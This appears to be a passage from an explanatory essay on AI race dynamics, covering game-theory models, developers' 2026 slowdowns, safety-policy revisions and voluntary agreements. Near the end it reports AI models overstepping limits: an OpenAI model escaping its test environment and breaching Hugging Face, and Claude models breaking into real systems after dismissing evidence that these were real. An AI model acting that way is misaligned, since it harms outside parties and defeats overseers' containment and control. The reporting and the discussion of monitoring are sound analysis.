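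The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the regression left out first-round choices. But after a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggested that leaders were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

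Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers because of how the rules work. Both players have the same number of rounds, and only Unsafe gains extra ground, so an outright winner must have chosen it more often. The finding illustrates how risk-taking wins a race when it brings speed, but it isn't evidence that real races work that way.

The experiment gives some support to the case for competition, since players seem to have responded more to each other than to the level of risk. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The stakes were also small, with bonuses of at most £5, and the gambling task measured appetite for risk rather than recklessness.

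Most importantly, the risk was private, so no participant could show indifference to a shared catastrophe. People who fall behind may act differently when everyone is in danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of such races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Experiments with AI players haven't tested this either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, again with private risk, and found no common strategy.

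### When one rival is reckless

Someone who worries about recklessness can accept that competition is dangerous but argue that each problem makes the other worse. If cautious players copy an opponent's Unsafe moves, one reckless entrant may lead them all to play Unsafe. The truce in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on both firms fearing disaster, so an entrant without that fear has little reason to slow down.

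The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how much one entrant could raise the risk of disaster. If a leader is 0.3 ahead of a single rival, everyone's capability is public, and both teams have an enmity of 0.3, the leader can take full safety precautions and still win, so there is no disaster. If the rival is replaced by an equally capable one that considers disaster no worse than defeat (an enmity of 1), the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster then rises from zero to 70%, although the leader's values haven't changed.

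If the leader refused to lower its safety, the entrant would win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be about 30%. The leader would prefer this to racing. It values a working AI controlled by the entrant at 0.7, so refusing is worth about 0.49 to it, while racing is worth only 0.3. But once the entrant has settled just below 0.7, the leader can retake first place by giving up a little safety. The entrant then cuts further, and the two continue until the leader is down to 0.3. To avoid this, the leader would have to commit in advance to losing.

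## What AI developers and governments have done under competitive pressure

No leading AI developer has committed in advance to losing to its rivals, but in 2026 two slowed some of their work with no guarantee that others would do the same. Their experience gives some idea of how much influence a developer loses by being cautious.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely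 more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment.

By one estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay will hardly slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI could speed up AI research. When the forecasters added the delay to their model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of 2 to 3 days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues.

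Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. This could matter more than the six-week delay because it recurs with every model. If the policy lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a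 driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

These estimates cover how much time the world gains but not how much influence Anthropic loses. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, even if it barely changes when someone builds dangerous AI. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's price is weak evidence about its long-run position.

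Anthropic was also unusually well placed to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that it was winning the race and had made a profit two quarters in a row. A leader can give up part of its lead and still come first, and it gains if everyone slows down and keeps their places. A developer in second place might lose far more by waiting. Some observers have also wondered about Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company's earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after it reportedly filed to go public.

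Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers probably waited only weeks. The decision shows that OpenAI would accept a short delay in a close race, but it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a long one.

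### What carelessness costs

Carelessness can also slow a developer down. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It also introduced new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20% according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the shift to safety would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A developer that skips precautions may thus have to add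 them after an accident, when it has less choice about the timing.

A developer may also have to pay in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The suits show that states, as well as rivals, can put pressure on a developer, but they are allegations about harm to individual users and don't concern extinction or the loss of control over AI.

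A fine or a pause of this kind could restrain even an agent with reckless values, if the agent wants influence and would lose some as a result. It would do much less to deter the kind of gamble that worries Christiano, because nobody would be left to sue if the gamble killed everyone, and the winner may gain more than any court could take away if it succeeded.

### When rivals lower their safeguards

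Both companies have also revised their safety policies to account for competitors' actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

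Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The conditions stop OpenAI from matching a careless rival completely, but the last one lets the least careful rival strongly influence how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal safety group makes recommendations under the framework, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee.

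In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by then the Hugging Face breach had happened and the company had decided that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response to an accident and a more capable model, so the episode isn't an example of a developer lowering its safety standards to match its rivals.

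Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction to OpenAI's. Anthropic had promised to pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to contain them. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, it dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, and a pause now depends on its leaders' judgement. Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. It still showed some restraint nine months later, when it delayed pretraining.

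A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explained why a developer that fears catastrophe might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping would leave the world with the 60% chance, so the developer has a reason to keep racing in the hope of the 80%. The rival may make the same estimates in its own favor, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

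The argument also assumes that taking part doesn't make the race more dangerous. If an extra competitor makes everyone hurry and lowers both figures by ten points, a developer with an even chance of winning gets 60% whether it stays or stops. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this kind of objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself.

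In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories are well placed to know, but they may also find it more comfortable to blame competition than their own employers.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it fits the 2026 experiment with paired players, in which people seemed to respond to what their opponents did and so may copy restraint as well as risk.

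None of this shows that a developer has reckless values in Christiano's sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called it "reckless" to build AI too fast, but he was objecting to haste. The clauses about competitors fit competitive pressure better than reckless values, since a company indifferent to catastrophe wouldn't need a rival's conduct as a reason to take more risk. Such a company might still want an excuse, so the wording of a policy can't reveal the company's values.

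### Agreements to restrain everyone

Christiano's second defence was that a cautious majority can stop a reckless minority. Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 bring many of the leading developers together, but neither gives the majority that power.

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Its commitments are voluntary, but some now have deadlines. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

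The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is more international and less specific. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

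The Accord therefore covers two large developers that stayed out of the Paris Call, while China belongs to neither agreement. Outside auditors could still help cautious companies by making it harder to hide new capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding them makes a truce harder to sustain. But if an audit reveals a company's dangerous project, a voluntary agreement gives its rivals no way to stop it.

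Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want further restrictions on AI development. Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk. The law would also make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At an earlier OpenAI staff meeting, Altman had raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises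 it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might struggle to agree on one.

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation. If so, the main obstacle in the US is a lack of political will. The Trump administration has treated AI as a race, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that thinks this way may accept audits but resist anything that would make it lose the lead.

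American rules also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and he wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. If Lifland is right, the companies in the Accord are not the kind of majority that Christiano's defence requires, even if they all keep their promises.

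Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has become much more worried about time. Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Unlike copying each other's strategies, a pause depends on people agreeing to hold back.

### Careless models

Christiano was writing about AI systems rather than the companies and governments discussed so far, and in 2026 some AI systems behaved recklessly in a more ordinary sense. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had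 discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation has misjudged the risk, and might have stopped if it had known the truth. But the error was also convenient, because taking the evidence seriously could have meant abandoning the task. A system that dismisses signs of danger whenever they interfere with its task may do as much damage as one that doesn't care about the danger.

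According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both traced their incidents partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Models trained this way sometimes find harmful shortcuts their developers didn't intend. If a model is rewarded for finishing a task but penalized little for causing harm, it could learn to give harm very little weight.

Developers could test this by giving a model unmistakable evidence that its surroundings are real. If it then stopped, misjudgement would be the better explanation. If it carried on, it would have shown that it was willing to harm someone to complete its task, but not that it was indifferent to catastrophe.

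The reckless agent in Christiano's argument also gains lasting influence from its gambles, whereas these models seem to have lost some freedom. Anthropic paused some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its closed test environments, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

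Careless models could still shift influence between the people who use them. If a company hands much of its work to AI agents that ignore warning signs, it may move faster than a rival that pays to monitor its agents closely. The first company would then have some of the advantages of recklessness even if all its leaders feared a catastrophe.
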